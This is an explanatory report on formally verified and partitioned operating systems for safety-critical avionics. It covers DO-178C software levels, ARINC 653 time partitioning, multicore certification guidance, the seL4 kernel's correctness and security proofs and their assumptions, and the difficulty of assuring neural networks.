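# Formally verified operating systems for safety-critical control, and whether verification can cover neural networks

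## Background: safety targets, operating systems, proof and neural networks

Formal verification is mathematical proof, usually checked by computer, that a system meets a written specification for every input the specification covers. Researchers have completed such a proof for the core of at least one small operating system, the seL4 kernel. Small operating systems matter most in aircraft, spacecraft and military equipment, where control software runs on real-time operating systems that guarantee programs will run by set deadlines. Designers of these machines now want to use neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on data. Engineers and regulators disagree about whether a neural network can be assured to the standard that flight software must meet.

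A single flight computer might run three programs: one that moves the control surfaces when the pilot moves the stick, one that draws the cockpit displays, and one that logs faults for the maintenance crew. Sharing a computer saves weight and wiring, but a fault in the logger could then affect the flight controls. Real designs mix jobs this way. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) describes an experimental lighting system on shared aircraft computers that serves both emergency lighting, at the most critical grade of aviation software, and cabin lighting, near the bottom of the scale. Before the flight computer may fly, its maker must convince a regulator that dangerous failures are rare enough and that the logger cannot make the flight controls fail.

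### The one-in-a-billion target

*System Design and Analysis* (2024), from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), defines a catastrophic failure condition as one that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the airplane. The probability of such a condition must be on the order of one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour or less, and no single failure may cause it, with narrow exceptions.

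The target of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, so they set a limit of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for all system-caused catastrophes together. Adding up every hazard on a real aircraft proved impractical, so they assumed at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the limit, which is 10⁻⁹.

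The target is therefore an allocation of risk based on round-number guesses, and the FAA treats it with some caution. It is not an accident-rate goal, it applies only to hazards that can be analyzed statistically, and meeting it is not enough if experience shows that the failure happens anyway. Engineers can measure the rate at which a pump wears out, but software does not wear out. A wrong line of code gives the wrong answer whenever the triggering input arrives, and there is no failure rate to look up.

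The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible, and testing long enough to observe a one-in-a-billion failure rate is also infeasible. Makers may rely instead on "development assurance", meaning disciplined development whose rigour rises with the harm a malfunction could do. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026), a proposal for certifying AI statistically, cites the target for flight control as proof that numerical thresholds can work for highly complex systems, but this overstates what the target shows about software.

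### Software levels and what Level A demands

DO-178C, a standard that the US body RTCA published in 2011, sets out how airborne software should be developed. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), which the FAA still lists as active, accepts DO-178C as one way, but not the only way, to comply with the rules. The standard has five levels, which correspond to how severe a failure would be.

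| Worst effect of a failure | Allowed probability per flight hour | Level | Code coverage that tests must reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ or less | A | modified condition/decision |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people | about 10⁻⁷ or less | B | every decision, both ways |
| Major: significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | about 10⁻⁵ or less | C | every statement |
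| Minor: slight loss of safety margin | about 10⁻³ or less | D | none |
| No safety effect | no limit | E | no objectives at all |

On the example computer, flight control would be Level A and the logger Level D or E. The displays would fall somewhere above the logger, depending on how badly a wrong reading could mislead the pilot.

Each level keeps the demands of the one below. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA, laid out the standard's implicit argument. At Level D, developers write high-level requirements for the software, trace them to the requirements of the whole system, and show that the finished code meets them. They must also show that any partitioning between programs holds. Level C adds low-level requirements, detailed enough to write code from. At Level B, someone other than the author must confirm many of the checks. Level A requires independent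 confirmation of more checks and sets the strictest coverage rule.

Modified condition/decision coverage, the Level A rule, requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose the code sounds a stall warning if sensor A or sensor B reports a stall. The decision "A or B" contains two conditions. The Level B rule requires only two tests, one in which A alone reports a stall and the warning should sound, and one in which neither does and it should not. Code that left out sensor B would pass both. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) gives three tests that satisfy the Level A rule: A alone true, B alone true, and neither true. Comparing neither with A alone shows that A can switch the warning on by itself, and comparing neither with B alone shows the same for B.

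The rule is a compromise between thoroughness and the number of tests. Testing every combination of n conditions takes 2ⁿ tests, while this rule needs a minimum of about n + 1. Hayhurst and colleagues report a count of the logical expressions in five Level A avionics units, in which two expressions had 36 or more conditions. Testing all combinations of 36 independent conditions at 100 tests a second would take almost 22 years. The rule misses some errors. If the programmer had written "exactly one of A and B" instead of "A or B", the same three tests would pass with full coverage, but the warning would stay silent when both sensors reported a stall. A tester working from the requirements would probably try that case, but full coverage does not require it.

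DO-178C grades development and testing but does not require developers to prove anything. A supplement, DO-333, sets out how proof can count toward the objectives, and under the FAA circular it applies only if a developer chooses to use formal methods. Holloway and Graydon found that the standard and its companion guidance often give no reason why a particular set of objectives should be enough. The result also depends on the requirements the software team receives, because a team can follow DO-178C faithfully and correctly implement bad requirements.

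### Certified, evaluated, proved

Security has its own scale, set by an international standard called the Common Criteria. A product's maker states its security claims in a document called the Security Target, and an independent laboratory examines them. Common Criteria (2022) defines seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7, which set how thorough the examination must be. EAL1 to EAL3 involve testing and increasing amounts of design information. At EAL4, the highest level a maker is likely to reach economically with an existing product, the developer also hands over the source code of the security functions. EAL5 adds semi-formal design descriptions, which are structured but not fully mathematical, and EAL6 adds a mathematical model of selected security policies.

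At EAL7 the developer must add a formal specification and a formal high-level design. This level requires a complete mapping between design and code but no proof about the code, and the evaluators must still confirm all of the developer's test results. The 2026 edition keeps the same scale, according to iTeh Standards (2026), a distributor of standards. A high level means that the claims were examined closely, even if they were modest.

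People often run three words together here, and the rest of the subject is hard to follow without separating them.

- *Certified* means that an authority accepted the evidence. Strictly, the FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and accepts the software as part of them.
- *Evaluated* means that a laboratory checked a product's security claims. Government schemes then issue certificates on the strength of such evaluations, which is one source of the confusion; atsec (2024), a security testing company, presents the two steps side by side in its introduction for developers.
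- *Proved* means that a theorem about the program holds under stated assumptions, whether or not any authority has looked at it.

A certified flight control program may contain no proof at all, and a proved kernel may have no certificate.

### What a proof gives that testing does not

A function that divides one 32-bit signed integer by another, after checking that the divisor is not zero, has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, or roughly 18 billion billion. A machine running a billion tests a second would need 584 years to try them all. But the function contains a single decision with a single condition, so two tests, one with a zero divisor and one with a nonzero divisor, achieve full modified condition/decision coverage.

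The function is wrong for exactly one pair of inputs. A 32-bit signed integer runs from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. Dividing the lowest value by −1 should give 2,147,483,648, which is one more than the format can hold, and on some processors this crashes the program. An experienced tester might think of trying the extremes, but a year of random testing at a billion tests a second has less than one chance in 500 of hitting the pair.

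Anyone who tries to prove the function correct runs into the bad pair quickly, because the argument has to cover every case:

- If the divisor is 2 or more in size, ignoring its sign, the result is at most half the size of the number divided, so it fits.
- If the divisor is 1, the result is the number itself, so it fits.
- If the divisor is −1, the result is the number with its sign flipped, which fits unless the number is −2,147,483,648.

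Once the programmer adds a check for that pair, three lines of reasoning cover all 2⁶⁴ inputs.

Brown, Delseny and colleagues, in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, a 2010 paper on the work that led to DO-333, single out requirements containing "always" or "never", which a finite set of tests cannot in general verify but a proof may. They also note that a proof covers each requirement completely but does not protect against missing requirements, and that somebody has to check the proof's assumptions. They expected testing of the final machine code to remain mandatory.

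Real programs are usually too long to verify by hand, so engineers use tools. In theorem proving, a person usually guides the argument and a computer checks every step. Model checking searches all possible behaviours of a mathematical model and produces a counterexample when a property fails. Abstract interpretation computes safe overestimates of what a program can do, such as an upper bound on its memory use. Cofer and Miller applied all three to an aircraft flight guidance system to show what evidence each could supply toward the DO-178C objectives, but they did not attempt a complete certification.

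### Kernels and the trusted computing base

The division proof assumes that the processor divides as its manual describes, that the compiler translates the source code faithfully, and that no other program overwrites the numbers during the calculation. The kernel is responsible for preventing such overwriting. It is the part of an operating system that runs with full hardware privilege and controls all other programs. The hardware allows only the kernel to change the settings that determine which memory each program may use.

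On the example computer, the kernel gives the logger a partition, which is a fixed share of memory and processor time, and switches between partitions on a timetable. A faulty logger can then damage only its own share, so it can stay at Level D. If it could reach the flight control program's memory, its developers would have to build it to Level A as well.

A single bad line in the kernel could break the separation of the three programs. The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. For this separation, it includes the kernel, the processor and the startup code, but not the logger. Engineers try to keep it small because less code has fewer places for errors and takes less work to prove correct. That is largely why researchers worked on proofs of kernels before proofs of whole systems.

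### Neural networks

A neural network is a program made of a great many simple sums. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers, the weights, and adds a constant:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

It then applies a simple function to the result, z. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. With weights 2 and −1 and a constant of −3, the inputs 4 and 1 give z = 4 and an output of 4, while the inputs 1 and 1 give z = −2 and an output of 0. The units are arranged in layers. Each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs, and the last layer's outputs are the network's answer. Engineers use an algorithm to set the weights instead of choosing them by hand. They start with random weights, then repeatedly run the network on examples, measure the error, and have the algorithm adjust every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it.

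This breaks the chain of requirements on which DO-178C depends. The code that runs a network is mostly a short loop of multiplications and additions, and a developer can trace every line to a requirement such as "multiply the inputs by the weights". A few tests would reach full coverage. But the same loop could steer an aircraft or sort photographs depending on its weights, and a developer cannot trace an individual weight to a requirement, such as a rule about stalls. Luettig and colleagues give much the same reason why current aerospace standards do not apply directly to machine learning. They say that the data specify the behaviour and that inspecting the model's internals provides only limited verification. In 2024 they wrote that commercial aircraft contained no AI components, even in the entertainment system.

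Requirements are much easier to write for a neural network with few inputs. According to Levy and Perl, the networks built for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, have 300 units each. Their inputs are a handful of numbers, such as the distance and heading of the other aircraft, so an engineer can write requirements for them as ordinary inequalities. For example, if the other aircraft is beyond a certain distance and below a certain speed, the network must not order a turn. A network that detects runways in camera images may have millions of inputs, three for every pixel, and no one has an inequality over pixels that defines "runway". Luettig and colleagues reviewed 70 articles on AI in aerospace and found a cluster of computer vision applications that were both complex and critical, so some of the networks that are hardest to specify are also ones whose failure would matter.

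## How a partitioned real-time operating system keeps programs apart

The kernel on the example flight computer must protect flight control from the logger no matter what the logger does. Designers took the basic approach from computer security, where the goal was to prevent leaks of secret information.

### One computer that behaves like several

John Rushby's *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (1981) proposed the separation kernel. Designers of that period built kernels to enforce a single secrecy policy across a whole machine, which interfered with ordinary work. A print spooler, for example, had to run at the highest classification to read everyone's files, but the policy then barred it from deleting the less secret ones after printing them. Designers exempted the spooler from the policy, but every program they exempted had to be verified along with the kernel.

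Rushby started from separate boxes instead. One of his examples is a device that encrypts traffic between a computer and a network. A "red" box handles the unencrypted data and a "black" box handles the network. One line between them runs through an encryption unit. A second line carries unencrypted packet headers through a small "censor" program, which checks that they look like headers. No other line leads out of the red box, so the software in it can be large and buggy, and only the censor's software is critical to security.

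A separation kernel reproduces this arrangement on one processor. Each program runs in an environment indistinguishable from its own machine, connected to the others only by the listed channels. The kernel contains no secrecy policy.

Rushby suggested proving that no unlisted channels exist by cutting the listed ones. For example, flight control might pass fault reports to the logger through a shared area of memory. Cutting that channel means replacing the area, on paper, with two, one that flight control writes and one that the logger reads. If the two programs are then completely isolated, the shared area was the only channel between them.

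Isolation itself then needs a precise definition. Suppose that an operation on the logger's behalf takes the whole machine from state S to state T. Write L(S) for the part of the state that the logger can observe, and F(S) for the part that flight control can observe. Two conditions must hold:

L(T) = the state that a private machine for the logger would reach from L(S)

F(T) = F(S)

The logger's side changes exactly as it would on a private machine, and flight control's side stays the same. Four other conditions cover input and output devices and the choice of the next operation.

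Rushby illustrated the idea with a working kernel, the Secure User Environment, which the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment in England had built for a PDP-11/34 minicomputer. The kernel took up about 5,000 words of memory, including its data. It had no timetable, so each program kept the processor until its own code handed over. Rushby accepted this because the machine did only one job, so a program that kept the processor too long threatened reliability but not secrecy. On the flight computer, a logger stuck in a loop would never hand over and flight control would stop, so avionics needs separation in time as well as in memory.

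### Why aircraft makers want partitions

Aircraft makers traditionally gave each function its own computer. This contained faults well because the functions shared so little, but it took a lot of hardware. Rushby's *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* (1999), a report for the FAA and NASA, cites as many as 50 processors across the major functions of a large airliner. Integrated modular avionics instead runs several functions on a shared computer, which removes the natural barriers between them.

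Without a replacement for those barriers, developers would have to build the displays and the logger to Level A along with flight control. Partitions avoid this, but the kernel that enforces them then has to be built to Level A. The FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024) states that partitioning software should have at least the level of the most critical software it separates.

Rushby argued for partitions even between two Level A programs, because certification is better at showing that a program does its job than at showing that it never does anything else, and sharing a computer creates new routes for unintended effects. He attributed the loss of the Phobos I spacecraft to a keyboard buffer that overflowed into the memory of a critical flight control function. In his account of the Clementine spacecraft, a software fault sent garbage over a shared data line, and an attached device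 interpreted it as a command to fire all the thrusters without limit.

His benchmark, which he called the "Gold Standard", was that a partitioned computer should contain faults as well as separate processors joined by dedicated lines would. He credited engineers at Collins with a more practical version, in which software in one partition must not affect the behaviour or performance of software in another. A supplier can then test flight control software with the other partitions empty and rely on the results after they are filled. This version needs qualifying when programs exchange data, since some effects are then intended.

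### Separation in space

The memory management unit, a part of the processor, enforces most of this separation. Whenever a program reads or writes an address, the unit checks it against a table that the kernel has filled in for that program's partition. If the table does not allow the access, the hardware stops the instruction and hands control to the kernel. At each switch between partitions, the kernel saves the processor's registers, which hold the values in use, and loads the next partition's registers and table. Most modern processors also operate devices through memory addresses, so the same tables determine which partition can move an actuator.

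General-purpose memory management units are more complex than partitioning requires, because they support flexible allocation, while a flight computer can fix each partition's memory before takeoff. Rushby worried about the extra circuitry because radiation can flip a bit in a chip, and one flipped bit in a translation table could make a partition write systematically into another's memory. He preferred simple units, ideally with hardwired values.

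Disk controllers and network cards often bypass the memory unit and write straight into memory. This is called direct memory access, and it saves the processor from copying every byte. The logger cannot write into flight control's memory, but it could give its disk controller an address there. The Secure User Environment prevented this by banning direct memory access altogether. Rushby's later report suggested cutting or hardwiring some of a device's address lines so that the device can reach only its own partition's memory. Newer systems can instead use a second memory unit, called an IOMMU, to check the devices' accesses. Heiser's *seL4* (2026) describes its use in systems built on the seL4 kernel, whose correctness proof is the subject of the next section.

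### Separation in time

ARINC 653 is the main avionics standard for partitioned operating systems. According to SAE International's *Avionics Application Software Standard Interface, Part 0, Overview of ARINC 653* (2025), its primary objective is a common programming interface, so that the same application can run on different vendors' systems. The standard also sets the scheduling model, in which partitions run in fixed windows within a repeating period called the major frame. Each partition schedules its own tasks inside its windows.

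Suppose the example computer has a frame of 100 ms. Flight control needs 10 ms in every 25 ms, the displays need 30 ms per frame, and the logger needs 20 ms, which leaves 10 ms spare. Between flight control's four windows are four gaps of 15 ms. The displays fill two of them. The logger's 20 ms do not fit into one gap, so the engineer has to split them across the other two.

| Window (ms) | Partition | Length (ms) |
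|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | Flight control | 10 |
| 10–25 | Displays | 15 |
| 25–35 | Flight control | 10 |
| 35–50 | Displays | 15 |
| 50–60 | Flight control | 10 |
| 60–75 | Logger | 15 |
| 75–85 | Flight control | 10 |
| 85–90 | Logger | 5 |
| 90–100 | Spare | 10 |

Now let the logger enter an endless loop at 65 ms.

- At 75 ms a hardware timer, which the kernel set when the logger's window opened, interrupts the loop. The kernel saves the logger's registers and starts flight control on time.
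- At 85 ms the kernel resumes the logger where it stopped, which is inside the loop. At 90 ms the timer interrupts it again.
- At 100 ms the next frame begins, and flight control runs at 100, 125, 150 and 175 ms, exactly as it would have done anyway.

Flight control still gets its 40 ms in every frame, and the displays still get their 30 ms. The logger wastes only its own 20 ms per frame until something restarts it. The kernel takes the processor from every program when its window ends, so it does not need to detect the loop. The logger cannot switch off the timer or halt the processor, because the hardware reserves those instructions for the kernel. Rushby warned that some commercial processors had flaws that let ordinary programs hang them, so engineers need to know the defects of the exact chip version they use.

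The logger could still do harm if its window ended while it held a device that flight control needed. Seizing the device might leave it in an inconsistent state. Rushby therefore recommended giving each shared device its own small partition, which handles requests so that one client cannot disrupt service to another.

Fixed windows waste time because if the displays finish early, no other partition can use the remainder. Xen Project's *What is the ARINC653 Scheduler?*, which describes a version for the open-source Xen system, notes that the windows stay fixed whether or not a partition has any work. Fixed windows also slow responses. If the pilot presses a display button at 50 ms, just as the displays' second window closes, the displays cannot react until 110 ms. The table also omits the time the kernel spends switching, which shortens a partition's window. *Design of major time frame for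 ARINC 653 partitioned real-time systems* presents an algorithm for reducing the number of switches.

Complying with ARINC 653 does not assure robust partitioning, according to a warning in the standard quoted by Rapita Systems, a company that sells verification tools. A vendor has to demonstrate robust partitioning separately.

### What the schedule leaves shared

The schedule guarantees flight control 10 ms of processor time, but how much work it can do in that time can vary. Processors keep recently used data in a cache, a small and fast memory. By 75 ms the logger has filled the cache with its own data, so flight control has to fetch much of what it needs from slower main memory. If flight control takes 8 ms with its data already in the cache and 10.5 ms without, it will miss its deadline even though its window opened on time. Rushby wrote that worst-case times twice the average were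 not uncommon on processors with hardware tuned for speed. Engineers therefore have to make each window long enough for the slow case.

Memory traffic can also spill over from one partition's window into the next. If the logger starts a large disk transfer at 74 ms, the disk controller will still be using the memory bus, the link between processor and memory, when flight control starts at 75 ms. Preventing this takes measures that Rushby called "draconian". The kernel can stop a partition's devices before switching, or block access to them for the last few milliseconds of each window.

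The same effects can leak information. A program can time its own memory accesses to estimate how much of the cache the previous program used, and so learn something about what that program was doing. Engineers call this a timing channel. It hardly affects the safety of the example computer, but it is a serious problem on a machine that keeps secret and unclassified data apart. Fixed windows do not close this channel. According to Heiser, the proof of seL4 cannot exclude such leaks either, because the formal descriptions of the hardware leave out timing.

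### Several cores at once

On a single core, these disturbances are left behind by programs that have already stopped. On a multicore processor, programs run at the same time and share memory, buses and often caches, so they can slow each other down while running. Suppose flight control runs on one core and the displays on another, and heavy drawing makes flight control's 8 ms of work take 30% longer, or 10.4 ms. The kernel still opens and closes the window on time, but the command to the control surfaces is late. The delay depends on what the displays are drawing, so a test with a simple picture might never reveal it.

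Certification authorities first addressed this in a position paper called CAST-32A. Formal guidance followed in EASA's *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022), from the European regulator, and in the nearly identical FAA circular of 2024, AC 20-193, which the FAA listed as active in 2026. Neither is binding, and an applicant may propose another way to comply. The guidance applies when at least two cores are active and any of the software is Level A, B or C. For Levels A and B, it asks the applicant to:

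- document the chip, the active cores, the software, and the settings that control shared resources;
- identify every "interference channel" through which activity on one core could affect software on another, and verify the measures against it;
- show that worst-case demand for memory, buses and other resources does not exceed what the chip can supply;
- show that all the software works and finishes on time with everything running, and test the data that passes between programs;
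- detect failures inside the processor and contain their effects, if necessary with a "safety net" independent of the chip.

At Level C, the applicant may skip the resource and failure-handling items. The applicant may also skip interference analysis if the safety analysis does not require robust partitioning, but must then test all the programs together.

Robust partitioning is very valuable commercially under these rules. For timing, the FAA defines it to mean that no partition uses more than its allotted time, whether the other cores are idle or all busy. An applicant who demonstrates this, along with the separation of memory and other resources, may verify each program and measure its worst-case execution time separately. Otherwise, programs exposed to interference must be tested on the real chip with all the others running, so a change to the logger could require testing flight control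 again. The guidance does not cover systems that move programs between cores during flight.

Software can put a firm limit on some of the interference. Ruiz, in *A Certifiable Approach to Multicore Using Ada*, describes a small support library from the company AdaCore that fixes each task to one core. When tasks on different cores need the same data, they queue for a lock in order of arrival. With n cores and a longest locked operation of C, a task waits at most

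B = (n − 1) × C

With four cores and locked operations of up to 20 microseconds, a core waits at most 60 microseconds for the other three, and an engineer can add that to the time budget. Ruiz acknowledges that many interference channels lie deep in the hardware, where software cannot manage them directly and they are hard to model precisely.

Most of the industry still avoids the problem. In Aerospace Innovations' *The March To Multicore Processors Continues*, from mid-2026, Sam Thompson of Rapita Systems says multicore chips are everywhere in civil and military aircraft, but most run only one core. Switching off the others avoids a certification process that Thompson calls "expensive, complex, and time-consuming". Gary Gilliland of DDC-I, which sells an avionics operating system, says some customers can enable the other cores later without recompiling their applications. An applicant who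 does so is still expected to reassess whether the certification guidance applies.

The people in that article work for companies that sell multicore tools and systems, so their admission about single cores is more credible than their optimism. Thompson also reports that regulators differ on what evidence they accept. Vendors evidently expect demand for help with certification, since Rapita and Wind River announced a combined certification package in June 2026, according to Military Embedded Systems' *Integrated DO-178C multicore certification solution will debut from Rapita, Wind River*.

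Isolation is even weaker on the chips best suited to neural networks. Olivier Charrier of Wind River says graphics processors and neural accelerators often lack the partitioning hardware that ordinary cores have, so designers typically assign the whole accelerator to one partition. Jay Thomas of the tool company TASKING considers interference among hundreds of graphics cores impossible to characterize, and sees designers running several copies of the system instead.

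### Systems in service

Two computers from CMC Electronics illustrate how much public evidence is usually available. Aviation Today (2021) reported that Transport Canada had authorized CMC's PU-3000 that March, making it the first multicore avionics computer approved at Level A. Green Hills Software's *Multicore Execution at DO-178C DAL A* identifies its operating system as Green Hills' INTEGRITY-178 tuMP, a relative of the INTEGRITY-178B system known for its security evaluation. The PU-3000 is approved as a flight director, which computes steering guidance. Approval of CMC's MFD-3068 cockpit display, which runs the same system, followed a few months later. A source outside the vendor therefore supports the PU-3000's approval, but the identification of its operating system depends on Green Hills.

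Collins Aerospace obtained an FAA authorization in 2024 for a display that runs with all its cores enabled. ASDNews' *Collins Aerospace Receives First-Ever FAA Approval* (2024) describes the display as certified for civil and military aircraft, and AviTrader identifies it as the MFD-4068. The two articles share a quotation from a Collins vice president and much of their wording, so they amount to one source. Wind River says its VxWorks 653, version 3.0.1.1, played a critical role.

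Collins called this the first such FAA approval, although CMC's had come three years earlier. Green Hills Software's *CMC Electronics* explains that Transport Canada issued the CMC approvals and the FAA accepted them reciprocally, so Collins may well have been the first to receive one directly from the FAA. These authorizations cover the equipment, and installing it in a particular aircraft needs separate approval.

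PikeOS, from the German company SYSGO, and LynxOS-178, from the American company Lynx, compete for the same work, but it is harder to find confirmation from outside the vendor that either runs on a particular computer. A vendor can also be linked to a programme without its software being in service. In June 2026, for example, SYSGO offered to support SAETA II, a Spanish combat training system led by Airbus, according to Military Embedded Systems' *SYSGO will support SAETA II program with European safety-critical software*.

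The evidence for commercial partitioned systems in spacecraft is weaker. Wind River says in *NASA's Nancy Grace Roman Space Telescope* (2026) that it is proud to contribute to the telescope, but the company sells both partitioned and ordinary operating systems, so this alone does not show that the telescope uses a partitioned one. Heiser reports that MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which is not a commercial vendor, has built a satellite operating system, Magnetite, on seL4.

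## What has been proved about the seL4 kernel and what the proof assumes

Everything in the previous section depends on the kernel setting the memory tables and the timer correctly. Researchers at the Australian institute NICTA and at UNSW Sydney finished the first correctness proof of seL4, a general-purpose kernel, on 29 July 2009, according to *seL4 News* from the seL4 Foundation, which now maintains the kernel.

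seL4 is a microkernel, which means that it contains only what has to run with full hardware privilege. File systems, network software and nearly all device drivers run as ordinary programs. This kept the kernel to about 8,500 lines of C at the time of the first proof, while mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines.

### From specification to C code

Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, set out the proof as a chain that links four descriptions of the same kernel:

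- The abstract specification describes what each kernel call does but not how. Where several results would be acceptable, it allows all of them.
- The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms. The team wrote a working prototype in Haskell, a programming language close to mathematical notation, and a tool translated it into the language of the proof checker, Isabelle/HOL.
- The C code is the kernel that people compile and run. Programmers wrote it by hand to make it fast.
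- The binary is the machine code that the compiler produces from the C.

Each link is a refinement proof, which shows that everything a detailed program can do is allowed by a more abstract description. If the C code refines the executable specification, and the executable specification refines the abstract one, then the C code also refines the abstract one. The proof puts no conditions on the programs running on the kernel. They may make any call and change any memory they can access, so the result holds even if they are buggy or hostile.

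One of the kernel's small operations is choosing which thread runs next. A thread is a single sequence of instructions that the kernel can start and stop. For example, flight control and the displays might be ready to run, with flight control having the higher priority, while the logger is waiting for a message.

The abstract specification lets the kernel pick any ready thread, or an idle thread that does nothing, so here it may pick flight control, the displays or idle. The executable specification searches a set of queues from the highest priority down and takes the first ready thread it finds. In this case it takes flight control, which the abstract specification allows.

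To prove this for every situation, the team defined a relation R that holds between an abstract state a and a detailed state d when the two describe the same situation. They then proved, for every kernel operation:

if R(a, d) holds and the detailed kernel can step from d to d′, then the abstract kernel can step from a to some a′ for which R(a′, d′) holds

If the two kernels start in matching states, they still match after one step, and therefore after any number of steps.

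In an early version, a thread could stay in its scheduler queue after it had stopped being ready, so the scheduler checked each thread before choosing it. Without that check, the kernel might have run the waiting logger. The abstract kernel never runs a waiting thread, so the proof would have failed. The team later redesigned the scheduler so that the queues hold only ready threads. They then had to prove that every kernel operation preserves this property, which is called an invariant. Verifying the redesign took nine person-months. The whole proof contains more than 150 invariants, and they took about 80% of the effort of linking the two specifications.

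A kernel that always chose the idle thread would also satisfy this part of the abstract specification. The executable specification rules this out by fixing the order of priority. Anyone relying on a refinement proof therefore needs to read what the specification permits.

Student projects and work on a port exposed 16 defects in the C code before the main work of verifying it began. The proof exposed another 144. Many were typing mistakes or misreadings of the specification. For example, the interrupt controller on Arm processors returns 255 when no interrupt is waiting, but one line of the C code checked for zero instead. With these defects fixed, the proof implies that, if its assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes, enters an endless loop or follows an invalid pointer.

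### From C code to machine code

A compiler can mistranslate a correct program, and GCC, the compiler used for seL4, is itself hundreds of thousands of lines of code. The team first tried compiling the verified kernel with CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof, but the kernel crashed. The team's instructions to the linker, the tool that joins the compiled pieces, caused the crash because they relied on GCC-specific behavior.

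The team then chose to check GCC's output directly. One tool turns the machine code of each function into a mathematical description, using a model of the Arm instruction set that other researchers had tested against real chips. Automatic solvers then try to show that the machine code does the same as the C function. At a moderate optimisation setting, this worked for every function in the original proof except those that operate the hardware directly. At the setting normally used for seL4, it worked for 214 of 266 functions as of the 2014 paper. Heiser's *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* (2021) announced the same kind of result for 64-bit RISC-V, an open processor design.

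### Capabilities and memory

seL4 controls access through capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable token that identifies one object, such as a page of memory or a message channel, and the rights its holder has over that object. The kernel keeps all capabilities in protected storage, and programs refer to them by position, so a program cannot invent one or add rights to it. On the example computer, flight control would hold a capability to send on the fault-report channel, and the logger would hold one to receive. If the logger has no capability for flight control's memory, no call it makes can reach that memory. A holder can also give out copies with the same or fewer rights and revoke them later.

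Many other systems attach a list of permitted users to each object. This makes possible an attack called the confused deputy. Suppose a file service is allowed to overwrite the flight plan but the logger is not. The logger asks the service to save a log and gives the flight plan as the destination, and the service uses its own permission to overwrite the plan. Under seL4 the logger would have to hand over a capability for the destination, and it has none for the flight plan. Heiser writes that all commercial embedded operating systems but one use lists and are open to this attack.

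An ordinary kernel draws on a shared pool of memory for its own records, such as the one it keeps for each thread. A logger that kept creating threads could empty the pool, and flight control might then be unable to start one. seL4 instead keeps a fixed amount of memory for itself at startup and gives the first program capabilities for all the rest. To create a thread, a program must supply the memory for the kernel's record from its own share, so the logger can exhaust only its own memory.

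This design also helped with the proof. Every kernel record lies in memory that some program supplied, so the kernel's own data is divided along the boundaries between programs. Klein and colleagues found this division essential for stating the security theorems.

### Integrity, availability and confidentiality

A correct implementation of a badly designed specification would still be insecure. The team therefore proved security properties of the abstract specification, and because the C code refines that specification, the properties also hold for the code. Each property refers to a policy, p, which groups the system's objects by owner and lists the rights each owner has over the others. In the example, p lets flight control send to the logger but gives the logger no rights over flight control.

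**Integrity** means that a program cannot change anything that the policy does not let it change. For any state s that conforms to p, and any step from s to s′ while the logger is running:

if p gives the logger no right to change object x, then x has the same value in s′ as in s

A companion theorem, authority confinement, shows that s′ also conforms to p, so the logger cannot acquire new rights in one step and use them in the next. This holds only for sensible policies, which must not, for example, let an untrusted program pass capabilities to a different owner.

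**Availability** means that a program cannot take away resources that belong to another. Klein and colleagues derive it from the other two properties, since programs that are fully isolated cannot deny each other anything. For a logger isolated from flight control, it amounts to this:

if the logger runs from s to s′, then flight control has the same memory and capabilities in s′ as in s

It does not cover processor time, which needs the separate analysis described below.

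**Confidentiality** means that a program cannot learn anything that the policy does not let it learn. One run of the system is not enough to define this, because a change in the logger's memory does not reveal where the information came from. The theorem instead compares two runs. Suppose that states s and t look the same to the logger but differ elsewhere, for instance in a destination that the displays hold in secret. Then:

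if s and t look the same to the logger, and also agree on the running partition's data whenever p lets that partition inform the logger, then the states one step later, s′ and t′, look the same to the logger

If the displays have no channel to the logger, changing the secret destination makes no difference to anything the logger can observe.

Confidentiality took about 41 person-months to prove, compared with 7 for integrity and authority confinement together. Much of the difference came from choices that the abstract specification left open. If a specification allows a visible flag to be either 0 or 1, a program that sets the flag to match a secret bit is a valid refinement, but it leaks the secret. The team had to remove every such choice that a program could see. They also changed the scheduler so that partitions take turns in a fixed order, much as under ARINC 653, because otherwise one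 partition could signal to another by influencing which ran next.

Systems that rely on the confidentiality theorem must switch off all interrupts except the timer's, so device drivers have to check their devices repeatedly instead. The security theorems also apply only once the system's setup matches the policy. The team wrote a startup program that creates the objects and capabilities on a given list, and proved the program's design correct. The seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists verified startup for only one 32-bit Arm version.

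### What the proofs assume

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* gives the main assumptions:

- **Hardware.** The processor and memory work as the model describes. The proofs do not apply if radiation flips a bit in memory, for example.
- **Assembly code.** About 340 lines on Arm, written directly in processor instructions, handle entry to the kernel, exit from it and some hardware operations. People have reviewed these lines, but no proof covers them.
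- **Boot code.** The proofs begin once the kernel is loaded and in a consistent state. This leaves out about 1,200 lines.
- **Caches and address translation.** The kernel has to clear outdated entries from the processor's caches and from its store of recent address translations. The proofs take for granted that it does so correctly.
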